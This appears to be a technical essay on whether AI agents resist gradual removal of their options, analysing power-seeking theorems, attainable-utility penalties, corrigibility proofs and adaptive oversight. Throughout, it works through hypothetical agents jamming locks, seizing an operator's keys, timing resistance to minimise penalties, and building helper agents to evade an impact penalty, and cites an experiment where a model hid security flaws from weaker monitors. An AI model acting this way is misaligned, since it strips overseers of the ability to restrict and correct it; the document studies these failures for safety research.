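But the conclusion is weaker for a single lock than for shutdown. Suppose the fact-finding agent would discover 101 facts at the second step with all its tools, 80 if a lock removed one tool, and none if it were shut down. If it values early and late facts equally, it will give up at most 20 early facts to keep the tool, because losing it would mean discovering only 21 fewer later.

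If the removal doesn't affect the agent's goal, both statements in the theorem are true, but neither gives the agent a reason to resist. A robot that only wants room 7 would give up *e* for a future with an extra *ke* and room 4 unlocked. It would give up just as much for the extra *ke* with room 4 locked.

The First Theorem is harder to extend. It allows only two next states, pressed and unpressed, and the agent's action can change only how likely each one is. For an isolated lock, "locked" and "unlocked" can replace these states, and the argument should still work even though the agent keeps running in both. In a series, if the agent jams the first lock, the operator might give up or come back with a stronger one. The agent's action then changes what happens after the door stays open, which the theorem's setting rules out.

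The 55-outcome example also has a counterpart to the theorem's result about causing a press. Under 82% of goals, the robot prefers that the first lock turn, so it would have a reason to help turn it if the operator hesitated.

Other work on shutdown gives only a starting point for a sequential theorem. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) note that one can define a separate one-step shutdown problem at each step of a longer interaction by grouping all the agent's earlier decisions together. This describes the choice at each lock but does not establish when a far-sighted agent would act. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies shutdown when the human and the AI have different private information. It leaves sequential settings to future work because they may create new incentives to avoid shutdown.

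A proof that far-sighted agents tend to resist early would need assumptions about how many later removals one act of resistance prevents, how the reward lost by resisting changes over time, and how the operator responds. The corridor examples show that different assumptions can lead to immediate resistance, delayed resistance or none.

### Patience and reversals

Patience matters most when a series is slow. Suppose the operator turns one lock every ten steps and assigns the task at step 90, after turning the ninth lock. Until then, the robot does other work that gives a reward of 1 per step. At γ = 0.99, the expected loss from the series is worth 16.6 steps of that work at the start, so the robot would stop working for 16 steps if that prevented the whole series. At γ = 0.9, the same loss is worth only 0.0003 of a step. If the operator turned all nine locks and assigned the task by step 9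 instead of step 90, the loss would be worth 1.6 steps even at γ = 0.9.

A patient robot will not necessarily resist at the first opportunity. If it can stop the removals just as easily at step 80, patience also makes it more willing to wait for a better outcome.

A robot has less reason to resist removals that the operator might reverse, but for a far-sighted robot the reversal may have to be very likely before it stops resisting. Suppose the robot again maximises average reward, and the operator might reopen every room before assigning the task. Stopping the whole series for a penalty of 0.06 is still worthwhile unless the chance of reopening is above 85%. A short-sighted robot about to lose one of three rooms accepts the lock if the chance that the operator will reopen that room is at least 28%.

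### Agents trained not to resist

Thornley suggests looking for agents that violate one of his conditions. One candidate is Completeness, since an agent that violates it might have no preference between a long trajectory and a short one without being indifferent between them. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes how Cullen and colleagues (2026) tried to train agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. The training encourages agents to choose each available length equally often and to collect as many coins as possible in the time they have.

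Thorstad objects that this sacrifices performance. In his example, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses it and collects both coins, while a neutral agent often takes the short run and misses one.

A more basic problem for gradual restriction is that an agent that is neutral only about the length of the run can still have a strong preference about whether the operator locks room 4, since the run lasts just as long either way. Extending the neutrality to locks would not be straightforward, because a robot trained to end up with each possible number of locks equally often would cut the series short nine times in ten.

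*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also approaches shutdown through incomplete preferences. Its model attaches a yes-or-no shutdown variable to each act, so it too would need changes to represent a partial loss of options.

Developers could also try to make agents dislike tampering with the shutdown button. Thornley doubts that training could guarantee this, because an agent might learn to avoid only the methods it met in training and still use misleading arguments, a decoy button or other agents. Thorstad replies that developers would need to train this specific aversion only if the agent were otherwise willing to ignore people's requests. He compares an agent that heeds requests to a dog that wants to eat something it has found but prefers to drop it once told to. An agent that cares about human preferences need not be indifferent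 between obeying a shutdown request and evading it. The request is also evidence that carrying on may be dangerous.

In a series of removals, this evidence can favour either compliance or resistance. After three locks, the robot has more reason to think that the operator sees a danger in the rooms, and if it cares about that danger, this favours compliance. But it also has more reason to expect a fourth lock, which favours resistance if it does not care about the danger.

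Thornley also worries that an aversion might be too weak when the agent has a lot to gain. This is easy to miss in a series, because the early locks test the aversion only against small losses. Suppose training gives the robot that is waiting for a task an aversion to resisting equivalent to losing 0.1 of reward per step, and resisting has no other downside. If the robot is short-sighted, the aversion outweighs the loss from each of the first eight locks but not the loss of 0.167 from the ninth. If it is far-sighted and can stop the whole series at once, the aversion is too weak to keep it from resisting even the first lock.

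## Attainable utility and the penalty on resisting

To train an aversion to resisting, developers have to decide which acts count as resistance and how strongly to discourage them. *Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) is a training objective that makes the first decision unnecessary. It penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue a set of goals other than its own. A robot that jams a lock keeps access to a room it would otherwise have lost, which makes some of those goals easier to achieve. The penalty therefore discourages jamming even if nobody has mentioned locks to the robot. The strength of this effect depends on how much the operator removes at once.

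### What makes a restriction matter

An agent's *attainable utility* for a goal is the value it could achieve if it pursued that goal from now on. POWER is roughly the agent's average attainable utility over many goals.

In his essay series *Reframing Impact*, Turner used attainable utility to explain why some events matter to people. On his account, an event has an impact on someone if it changes how well they can achieve their goals. In this sense, locking room 4 has no impact on a robot that ranks room 7 highest.

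### The AUP objective

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed attainable utility preservation (AUP) as a protection against badly specified goals. They imagine designers who give an agent a reward function, watch what it does, and then correct the reward function, perhaps many times. An early mistake does lasting harm if the agent breaks something it needs for the corrected goal. Nobody knows the correct goal in advance, so the agent tries to preserve its ability to pursue a set of *auxiliary* goals. The designers hope this also preserves its ability to pursue the correct one.

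Let Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) be the agent's attainable utility for auxiliary goal *i* if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows the best policy for that goal. Let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The penalty for an action is

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

where the sum covers all the auxiliary goals. The agent then maximises

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a)/SCALE(s).

*R* is the reward for the agent's own task, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. SCALE stops the result from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards. It is usually the sum of the agent's attainable utilities if it does nothing.

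The penalty adds up the absolute change in attainable utility for each goal, so it can differ from the change in POWER. Suppose the robot exchanged room 4 for a new room. With independent uniform rewards, the corridor's POWER would stay at 10/11, but the average absolute change in attainable utility would be 1/66 per goal. When an act only preserves options, every change has the same sign, so the average absolute change equals the difference in POWER.

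Turner and colleagues penalise gains as well as losses in an agent's ability to pursue other goals, because designers must be able to correct the agent. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, hiding from the designers raises attainable utility for almost every goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it.

The choice of comparison matters as well. Turner and colleagues considered three, and each treats a lock differently:

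- *The starting state.* Once the operator has locked a door, the robot's situation differs from the one it started in, so the robot can reduce its penalty by jamming the lock.
- *A world in which the agent never acted.* If the operator locks a room because of something the robot did, the lock again counts as a change, and the robot has a reason to undo it.
- *Doing nothing at the present step.* The robot incurs no penalty for letting a lock turn, whatever it did before. AUP uses this comparison.

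### Five gridworlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grids, where an agent can move in four directions or stay still. In three, it earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square but may cause a side effect: pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner, bumping into a person, or disabling its own off-switch. In the fourth, it earns the reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, and the test is whether it then puts the vase back. In the fifth, it should reach its goal without stopping a pallet on its way to a person. A score hidden from the agent deducted 2 for each side effect.

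The auxiliary goals were 30 random reward functions, with γ = 0.996 and λ = 0.67. Most of the agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the grid.

| Agent | How it differs from AUP | Tests failed |
|---|---|---|
| AUP | | None |
| Decrease-only AUP | Penalises only losses of attainable utility | Off-switch |
| Starting-state AUP | Compares with the starting state | Off-switch, pallet |
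| Inaction AUP | Compares with never having acted | Vase |
| Model-free AUP | Looks one step ahead, without a model | Off-switch |
| Relative reachability | Earlier method that penalises lost access to states | Off-switch, vase |
| Standard | No penalty | Crate, person, off-switch |

In the off-switch grid, the agent must disable the switch to reach the goal, or it shuts down after two steps. The best outcome is therefore for it to leave the switch on and the task unfinished, which the AUP agent did. The decrease-only agent disabled the switch because staying on did not lower its attainable utility for any auxiliary goal. Since the two agents differed only in the penalty on increases, this is direct evidence that the penalty was necessary.

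The model-free agent left the switch alone only when the penalty weight λ was above 1, and at those weights it never reached the goal square in any of the grids. Reaching the goal ends the episode and reduces every auxiliary value to zero, so the agent receives 1 − λ, which is negative when λ is above 1.

Five random auxiliary goals were enough to prevent the side effect with the crate. Turner reports in his dissertation that AUP also worked in larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules. In the AXRP interview, he added that a single auxiliary goal was enough there. The off-switch removed all of the agent's options at once, and none of these experiments covered a partial loss.

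### Letting the lock turn and handing over the key

AUP compares an action with doing nothing, and the same comparison defines resistance. A robot incurs a penalty if it jams the lock on room 4, but not if it lets the operator lock the room.

But the operator may need the robot's help. Suppose the robot holds the key card to room 4 and will keep it if it does nothing. Handing it over lowers attainable utility for every auxiliary goal that ranks room 4 highest, so the robot incurs as large a penalty as it would for jamming the lock. The decrease-only variant is worse, since it penalises handing over the card but not jamming the lock. A penalty on increases alone would penalise jamming the lock but not handing over the card, which is what an operator removing permissions wants. However, it would not discourage the robot from breaking things.

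An operator can avoid the problem by cancelling the card remotely, so that the robot loses access even if it does nothing. Permissions that expire on a set date work the same way. But the robot is also penalized for renewing an expiring permission, even when the operator wants it to.

The comparison also treats temporary and permanent resistance differently. A robot that holds a door open incurs a penalty at every step, because letting go would allow the lock to turn, while one that wedges the door open incurs it only once. Removing the wedge later incurs the penalty again, because doing nothing would leave the door open.

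Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raised a similar case with Turner, from a paper by Krakovna. An agent opens a door on its way out, and the wind will break a vase unless the agent closes the door. AUP discourages closing it because that changes what would happen if the agent did nothing. Turner answered that AUP does not distinguish people's responses to the agent's actions from the wind blowing in, and that he knew of no clean way to separate the two.

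### Small removals need a heavier penalty

Turner and colleagues did not study removals in stages, but the ten-room corridor shows what would happen. Suppose the rewards are independent and uniform, both for the robot's own goal and for many auxiliary goals. The penalty here is averaged over the auxiliary goals, without SCALE. Suppose also, for this calculation only, that the robot can leave a room after entering it, so that using a room does not itself incur a large penalty.

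If the operator is about to lock the robot's favourite room, the robot gains an average of 1/11 per step by jamming the lock. For the auxiliary goals, jamming yields an average gain of only 1/110, which is the POWER that the first lock removes. The penalty cancels the robot's average gain when λ × 1/110 = 1/11, so λ must reach 10.

Now suppose the operator is about to lock nine rooms at once, including the robot's favourite. By preventing this, the robot gains 5/11 on average, and the average gain for the auxiliary goals is 9/22. The same calculation gives λ = 10/9.

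| Removal | Robot's average gain from blocking | Penalty before weighting | λ that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One room of ten | 0.091 | 0.009 | 10 |
| One room of five | 0.167 | 0.033 | 5 |
| One room of two | 0.333 | 0.167 | 2 |
| Five rooms of ten at once | 0.152 | 0.076 | 2 |
| Nine rooms of ten at once | 0.455 | 0.409 | 1.11 |

In general, if the operator locks *k* of *n* rooms at once, λ must reach *n*/*k*, which is 1 divided by the share of goals that lose value. A robot that loses its favourite room bears the full loss, while the penalty averages that loss over all the auxiliary goals, most of which are unaffected. The fewer rooms the operator locks in one step, the more the penalty understates the robot's reason to resist.

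These values of λ deter the robot only on average. At λ = 10, about 39% of robots about to lose their favourite of ten rooms would still jam the lock, because the gap between their best and second-best rooms is larger than average. Deterring every robot would take a λ of 110 when it stands to lose one room, but only about 2.4 when it stands to lose nine at once.

Restoring SCALE makes the difference larger. SCALE turns the penalty into a fraction, which the robot incurs once, while the reward from a better room accumulates. At γ = 0.99, λ must reach about 890 for one room and 55 for nine. This problem did not arise in the gridworlds because their agents could earn the task reward only once.

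A heavy penalty also interferes with useful work. In the original corridor, where the robot can never leave a room, entering any room lowers its average attainable utility from 10/11 to 1/2. With λ above about 2.4 and no SCALE, the penalty for entering exceeds the highest reward any room can offer, so the robot stays in the corridor. A λ of 10 would therefore keep the robot from doing its job as well as from resisting the first lock. Turner and colleagues suggest lowering λ until the agent does something useful, but in this corridor that procedure would stop at a value far too low to deter resistance to a single lock.

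Turner told AXRP that, even if a penalty like this worked, he would expect commercial pressure to make competing firms keep allowing their systems a little more impact until one of them went too far.

### When the agent can still resist later

The calculation above treats each removal as the agent's only chance to act. But attainable utility is measured as if the agent will follow the best policy for each auxiliary goal from the next step on, and that policy may include blocking later removals. Doing nothing now can therefore appear to reduce attainable utility very little.

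Turner and colleagues found this problem in their off-switch grid. They considered an auxiliary goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. They calculated that disabling the switch now incurs a penalty of only 1 if the agent can still disable it at the next step. If disabling it were compared with actual shutdown, the penalty would be 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the experiment's discount rate. This explains why the model-free agent failed.

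A series of locks makes the effect worse. Suppose the robot can take the operator's keys at any step, which prevents all the remaining locks. If it takes them before the first lock, it keeps ten rooms. If it waits one step, it can still take them and keep nine. The penalty for taking them at the start is therefore only 1/110, even though this prevents nine removals. Taking them just before the ninth lock incurs a penalty of 1/6. An agent that intends to take the keys at some point therefore incurs the smallest penalty by taking them immediately.

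One remedy is to compare longer stretches of time. The planning agents in the gridworlds compared "act, then do nothing until step nine" with "do nothing until step nine". The table applies this comparison to a robot that takes the keys before the operator locks any rooms. The operator will lock the robot's favourite room at some point.

| Locks covered by the comparison | Penalty before weighting | λ that cancels the average gain |
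|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 50 |
| 3 | 0.034 | 13.3 |
| 9 | 0.409 | 1.11 |

An operator who locks one door a week would need a comparison that covers nine weeks. Even then, a λ of 1.11 is enough only if the robot must act before the first door is locked. If its favourite room is ninth in the locking order, the robot can wait until two rooms remain and incur a penalty of 1/6 instead of 9/22. Deterring it on average then requires a λ of about 2.7.

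In the same interview, Turner described a version of "doing nothing" that included human review. The agent would press a button asking engineers to inspect its plan, then wait a month or two. If the engineers would shut it down, going ahead with the plan would leave it with far more attainable utility than waiting, so the penalty would be large. To cover gradual restriction, the engineers' response would have to include the whole schedule of removals. Turner had not pursued the idea, because he had become more pessimistic about using AUP for very capable systems.

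### Evading the penalty through a helper

AUP measures what the agent itself could achieve, so an agent might avoid the penalty by having something else act for it. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* develops this objection in a gridworld where a robot earns its reward when any robot reaches a blue button. The single auxiliary goal is to reach a red button. The robot can assemble a second robot from nearby parts.

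The robot programs its helper to do nothing for two turns and then pursue the blue button without restriction. Switching the helper on does not change the robot's attainable utility, because the robot could still reach the red button before the helper interfered. From then on, the robot does nothing, which AUP never penalizes, so the penalty does not constrain the helper.

In the corridor, the helper could jam locks and enter rooms while keeping the first robot out of them. The auxiliary values would not rise, because they measure only what the first robot could do. The helper's access benefits the first robot only if its goal is satisfied when the helper is in the room.

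Longer comparisons weaken the trick but do not remove it. If they assume that the agent will follow a particular policy, the helper can preserve the agent's attainable utility only while the agent follows that policy. When the policy is to do nothing, as in the experiments by Turner and colleagues, the helper cannot tell the comparison from what is really happening, so it must keep preserving the agent's attainable utility and is never completely free.

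The essay also gives a more general version of the objection that doesn't involve a helper. The penalty depends on what the agent could do in future, so the agent can reduce it by restricting its own future actions. For example, a robot that makes itself unable to turn can walk past the red button without becoming more able to press it.

One proposed reply is to choose an auxiliary goal whose value changes when the agent creates a helper. Stuart Armstrong, in a comment on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, answers that this requires a general way of recognising helpers, which he suspects is impossible. The penalty for creating one would also have to outweigh everything the agent gains afterwards, when it incurs no penalty.

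In the AXRP interview, Turner suggested a different change, which is to measure the agent's ability to pursue its *own* main goal and penalise it for greatly increasing that ability. This makes building a helper less attractive, because the agent would build one to do better at that goal. It also removes the effect of step size. When a robot jams the lock on its favourite room, the penalty is exactly λ times what the robot gains, so any λ above 1 deters it, however many rooms remain.

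However, the problem of later resistance gets worse. If the operator will lock the robot's favourite room ninth, taking the keys now gives the robot no more attainable utility than taking them next week, so a one-step comparison gives a penalty of zero. The general objection about self-imposed restrictions still applies. Turner himself said that one should not call a sufficiently capable AUP agent *corrigible*, meaning willing to accept correction. He also did not think AUP helped much against manipulation, except when the agent would manipulate people to gain power.

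### Ranking deference above everything else

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses a version of AUP as one safeguard among several. The agent maximises a weighted sum of five terms, listed here from the heaviest weight to the lightest:

1. waiting for human approval before acting;
2. keeping the off-switch working;
3. telling the truth;
4. having little impact, measured by a form of AUP for agents that cannot observe the full state;
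5. doing the task.

The weights must differ enough that no gain in the task can make up for a violation higher on the list. Nayebi proves that, with such gaps and a task reward bounded by *B*, an optimal agent in a one-round off-switch game waits for approval, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and minimises its impact. Nayebi describes a workshop version of the result as the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game. Nayebi also shows that people benefit on balance, assuming that the human always switches the agent off when its action would do worse than shutdown, and that immediate shutdown is not harmful on average.

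An agent with this design could not jam a lock without asking first. The approval term is what prevents this resistance, since a locked room does not affect the off-switch. The low-impact term could even work against the removal of an option, because Nayebi compares the agent's beliefs after an action with its beliefs about the present state. If those beliefs included the operator's locks, allowing a lock to turn would count as impact.

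Relying on the low-impact term alone would bring back the problem of small steps. Its weight must exceed 2*B*/|*c*| times the task's weight, where |*c*| is at most 1, and this rules out only acts with an impact of at least |*c*|. The required ratio is 220*B* for an impact of 1/110, as with one room of ten, and about 4.9*B* for nine rooms at once.

Nayebi extends the result to many rounds, with agents that learn the five terms imperfectly and may create other agents. He adds a meter for gradual loss of human control, which rises with each risky action. This setting suits a series of removals, but the theorem's conditions are very restrictive. One requires each of three safety margins to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of all the weights, with the task's weight multiplied by *B*. The third margin is smaller than the weight of the low-impact term, which is less than a quarter of that sum, so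 the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9.

An agent this impatient gives a reward two steps away little more than 1% of its full weight. The bound on the chance of failure also grows quickly with the number of rounds. At γ = 0.1, ten rounds multiply the effect of any learning error by about 1.1 billion. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee for a patient agent facing a series of locks, although such an agent might still behave well.

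### Setting λ from experience

The corridor calculations could find the right λ only because the goals had a known distribution. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, instead adjust λ while the system is running. They replace the auxiliary goals with *overseers*, which can be any programs that score actions, such as smaller language models. The penalty is the total difference between the overseers' scores for an action and their scores for a safe default. After each action, the system observes a loss between 0 and 1 and updates

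λ(next) = λ + η × (loss − α),

where α is the rate of harm the operator will tolerate and η sets the size of the adjustment. This rule comes from *conformal decision theory*, which controls average losses without assuming anything about the order or frequency of situations. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss falls to α or below in the long run. They assume that the default is always harmless, that every other action differs from it on at least one score, and that the system observes each loss accurately. A bounded delay or some random error in the observations weakens the guarantee only slightly.

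In one experiment, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three patches for each of 300 real software problems. Half the time, the experimenters told it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough patch. Ten copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, scored the patches, and each copy saw only four randomly chosen files from the project. The least thorough patch was the default.

| Method | Flawed patches chosen | Problems solved |
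|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 12.0% |
| α = 0.05 | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| α = 0.20 | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The system came close to its targets, but at α = 0.05 it gained only 2.3 percentage points over always choosing the default. In a text-based game with ethical choices, the violation rate was 10.9% with a target of 10%, compared with 21.5% without a penalty.

Learning the penalty from repeated failures suits 300 separate coding problems better than nine locks. Suppose the corridor penalty started with λ = 0 and used the coding experiment's η of 0.3 with α = 0.05. Each act of resistance would raise λ by 0.285, so λ would reach 10 after 36 acts and 10/9 after four. The robot might have taken the keys by then. Overman and Bayati say their method controls a long-run rate and is less suited to very rare catastrophes.

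An overseer could get around the problem of small steps by scoring whether an action interferes with a lock, whatever is behind the door. The penalty would then be the same for one room of ten as for one of two. But the developers would have to define interference, which AUP was meant to avoid.

### The operator's attainable utility

AUP protects the agent's options and only indirectly those of the people around it, a limitation that *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) also notes. Turner said on AXRP that the two are connected as long as people can correct the agent. If the agent can still do the right thing and its operator can still redirect it, he argued, the operator can't lose too much. He chose the agent's attainable utility partly because it is hard to specify everything a human could do.

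Turner later proposed a condition called *non-obstruction*, which directly concerns the human's attainable utility. Given a set of goals the human might have, an agent is non-obstructive if, for every goal in the set, the human does at least as well with the agent switched on as with it off. Turner regards corrigibility as a means to this end, since an agent that people can redirect is less likely to obstruct whichever goal they turn out to have.

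By this standard, handing over a key card is fine if the operator wants it back. Jamming a lock is obstructive if, for some goal the operator might have, an open room does more harm than the robot's work does good. But the standard allows a very useful robot to resist in small ways. Suppose the robot's work is worth 10 to the operator, and each lock it jams does 1 unit of harm. After jamming nine locks, the robot still leaves the operator better off by 1 than if it were switched off, so it isn't obstructive by this standard.

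Comparing each of the nine refusals with what would have happened if the robot had let that lock turn would catch them all. This would require estimating, at every lock, how well the operator could pursue each of their possible goals.

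## Where the assumptions fail for trained systems

The robot in the corridor knows where every door leads, has one fixed goal and always finds the best plan for it. A trained system may violate each of these assumptions. Depending on which one fails, resistance to a lock becomes less or more likely than the theorems imply.

### Choosing without optimising

The original theorems cover only optimal policies. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replaced optimality with a weaker property, *retargetability*. Take a procedure that chooses between two sets of outcomes, A and B, and whose choice depends on a parameter θ, such as a reward function. Let p(A | θ) be the probability that it picks something from A. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if some rearrangement φ of the parameter reverses every choice that favours A:

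if p(A | θ) > p(B | θ), then p(A | φ·θ) < p(B | φ·θ).

The same φ must work for every θ. In the paper's example, Pac-Man can die at once, reach a cherry or reach an apple. A player who picks the outcome with the highest reward is retargetable from death to fruit, because swapping the rewards of death and the cherry makes any player who preferred death prefer the cherry. Swapping rewards has no effect on a player who always picks death, so that player is not retargetable. Similarly, a robot in the corridor might leave locks alone under every reward function, in which case counting reward functions cannot predict that it will resist.

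If *n* different rearrangements work and no two of them ever produce the same parameter, then in every orbit at least *n* times as many parameters favour B as favour A. More ways of matching the smaller set to the larger one therefore guarantee a bigger majority, which the original paper left as an open question.

The guarantee is strong for an off-switch and weak for a single lock. Suppose the same room counts as a different outcome depending on whether the robot resisted. Resisting then leaves ten outcomes and complying leaves fewer, and *n* is how many separate copies of the smaller set fit into the larger one.

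| Rooms locked at once, out of ten | Copies that fit | Guaranteed share of goals for which resisting is at least as good | Actual share if all rewards differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 2 | 67% | 67% |
| 7 | 3 | 75% | 77% |
| 9 | 10 | 91% | 91% |

Turner and Tadepalli prove that the result covers many kinds of agent besides maximisers:

- agents that pick the worst outcome, since minimising a reward function is the same as maximising its negative;
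- agents that draw a few outcomes at random and take the best;
- *satisficers*, which pick at random among outcomes above a threshold;
- *quantilisers*, which pick at random from the top fraction of outcomes;
- *Boltzmann-rational* agents, which are exponentially more likely to pick an outcome the more valuable it is.

More generally, it covers any procedure whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of the available outcomes.

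These agents can still respond very differently to a particular lock. Suppose a robot chooses among rooms whose rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Jamming a lock doesn't reduce its reward, and reaching a room counts as the same outcome whether or not it jammed a lock. The robot is content with any room worth at least 0.8, and jams a lock only if it would otherwise have no such room. If the operator locks one of ten open rooms, the robot jams the lock for 2.7% of goals, compared with 10% for a maximiser. With two rooms open, the robot resists for 16% of goals and the maximiser for 50%. If the operator locks nine of ten rooms at once, the robot resists for 69% and the maximiser for 90%. This robot jams locks less readily than the satisficer in the theorem, which might pick room 4 at random and jam its lock even though room 7 would do.

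Imprecise choice can instead make an agent more likely to resist losing an option. Suppose jamming lowers the robot's reward by 0.1 per step. A Boltzmann-rational robot compares two plans: jam the lock and use the best room, or comply and use the best room left. At a "temperature" of 0.1, it is about 2.7 times as likely to choose one plan over the other if that plan is better by 0.1. It then jams a lock on one of ten rooms about 29% of the time, whereas an optimal robot would do so under 3.5% of goals. Most of the difference comes from robots that have no use for the room and jam the lock by mistake. When nine rooms are at stake, both figures are about 80%. Errors matter most when little is at stake, as in the early steps of removing options one at a time.

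### Being able to resist

For a learned policy, the parameter θ is the reward function used in training, and the procedure is the whole training process. Turner and Tadepalli apply their theory to *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player collects items in a temple full of traps. They ask whether an agent will have left the first room after 1,000 steps. If the reward depends only on the final screen, an ideal planner leaves under the great majority of reward functions, because far more screens are possible outside the room than inside it.

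A learning algorithm is retargetable if changing the rewards can change what its trained agent does, and this depends on how well the algorithm explores. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, does not get out of the first room under any reward for carrying items, so no change to those rewards can make it leave. A better algorithm might explore three more rooms and find a sword. If it trains an agent to stay in the first room with the key, the key must be worth more than the sword, and swapping the two rewards makes the agent leave. The paper also lists carrying both items as a possible outcome, and an agent that can do this does best by leaving, whichever item is worth more. Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, an algorithm designed for games with sparse rewards, to be more retargetable still. They describe their analysis as semi-formal and speculate that algorithms tend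 to become more retargetable as they become more impressive.

An agent that has never learned to jam a lock is in the same position as DQN. It accepts every lock under every reward function, but this is no evidence about a more capable agent the same developers train later. In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli attributed the harmlessness of agents at the time to this kind of incompetence rather than a lack of incentive.

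An agent may also develop skills unevenly. A software agent might learn to renew an expiring password long before it learns to restore its network access. It would then resist some removals in a series and accept others, and which ones it resisted would depend more on its skills than on its goals.

Retargetability also depends on which choices one compares. If an operator can send a robot to any of ten rooms, the robot is retargetable between rooms. But it may leave locks alone whatever its destination, in which case it is not retargetable between jamming locks and complying. Showing that an agent can be directed to many tasks therefore does not establish that it will resist losing the means to do them.

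### Options the agent cannot use

How much an agent loses when an option is removed also depends on what the agent knows. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy has a person choose the winning lottery ticket, yet it seems wrong to say that the person has the power to win.

Their version of POWER for limited agents avoids this by counting only what the agent would actually achieve. In the example with two hard-to-find final states, the agent first goes left or right. The left branch leads to two easy states, and the right branch leads to one easy state and both hard ones. With uniform rewards and an agent that maximises average reward, the two branches rank in opposite orders for an ideal agent and for one that cannot find the hard states:

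| Branch the operator removes | Ideal agent's loss of POWER | Limited agent's loss of POWER |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1/12 | 1/4 |
| Right | 1/6 | 1/12 |

The limited agent would lose three times as much from the removal of the left branch as from the removal of the right, but an operator who relied on ordinary POWER would expect the right branch to matter more. An untrained agent that acts at random would lose nothing on average from either removal.

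Removing an option that an agent does not know how to use has no effect on it, but an agent that knows how to use fewer options can still lose more on average when one is removed at random. Suppose the robot knows how to use only three of the ten rooms, and the operator locks one of the ten at random. Seven times in ten, the robot loses nothing. Otherwise it loses 0.083, so its average loss is 0.025. A robot that can use all ten rooms loses 0.009 on average, because it has more alternatives to the locked room.

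The timing of a removal matters if the agent is still learning. Locking a room before the robot learns to use it does not make the robot worse off at that moment, but locking it a month later might remove the robot's favourite. If the robot does not react to losing a room it could not use, the operator also learns little about its deference.

The agent must also know about the lock. The proofs for Markov decision processes assume that the agent always knows which state it is in, but a trained system may have only weak evidence that a removal is coming. Suppose jamming a lock lowers the robot's reward by 0.02 per step, and its favourite room is better than the next best by 0.091, the average gap for ten rooms. Jamming is worthwhile only if the robot thinks the operator is more than 22% likely to lock that room. An unannounced removal may give the robot no opportunity to resist, although a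 robot that has been through several may come to expect more.

### Which goals training produces

A count of reward functions predicts behaviour only if the functions resemble goals that training might produce. Turner questioned part of this connection between reward functions and trained goals in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. As Turner and Tadepalli summarise the argument, reward determines how a learning algorithm adjusts a network, and these adjustments affect what the network does in new situations but do not ensure that it will pursue reward there. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge using "reward function" loosely when they imply that it describes a trained agent's goals.

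If training rewarded the robot for entering room 7, it might have learned to seek out that room by any available route, or only to roll towards the seventh door. If the operator locks the door, a robot of the second kind may bump into it repeatedly without touching the lock, even though jamming the lock would have earned it more reward. A robot might also wedge open the door of a room that it has no use for, if doors often stuck during training and it earned rewards after wedging them open.

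Turner and Tadepalli speculate that different rewards would train different internal goals into an agent, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities. If so, the training process could be retargetable even if the trained agent did not care about reward, and their theory could still apply. But the result would be about the many agents that training could produce under different rewards, whereas an operator usually has one agent that is already trained.

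Turner's view of what the theorems require had therefore changed by 2022. The original paper predicted that its conclusions would extend to learned policies, and noted that reinforcement learning research aims to bring such policies closer to optimality. The later paper's results require retargetability instead of optimality, and the paper says they do not apply to agents that lack it. It still concludes that sufficiently advanced training would tend to produce power-seeking agents under most reward settings.

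Thorstad used the example of the old lady to object to the counting itself. On his most charitable reading, the theorems suggest that an agent willing to shut down was lucky, because slightly different training could easily have given it one of the many rearrangements of its values that favour staying on. Thorstad answers that an agent with some capacity to learn values, trained in reasonably well-chosen environments, need not have come close to acquiring most of those rearrangements.

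This objection applies equally to a single lock. Suppose the operator trained the robot to tidy room 7. Room 4 is the best room in one rearrangement out of ten, but that does not mean the robot had a one in ten chance of coming to prefer it.

Training sometimes produces unintended goals. Thorstad cites an agent that learned to open chests with keys and also came to value collecting keys. When there were plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. He expects such errors to become rarer and smaller as systems learn from a wider range of material, and notes that a language model can explain why hoarding keys would be a mistake. His evidence includes GPT-4o's sensible answers to hypothetical questions. Those answers show that the model understood the mistake, but they are weaker evidence of how an agent would act if it were losing a tool.

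The example is especially relevant to gradual restriction because a key is a kind of permission. An agent that values a key card for its own sake has a reason to keep the card even if it opens nothing. Cancelling that card would not lower the agent's POWER, so the theorems give no reason to expect resistance, but the agent could still resist because it values the card.

### Goals that fit the training data

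Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, answer part of Thorstad's objection by considering only the *training-compatible goal set*, the reward functions under which the trained agent's action is optimal in every state it visited during training. Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" are both compatible with that training. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

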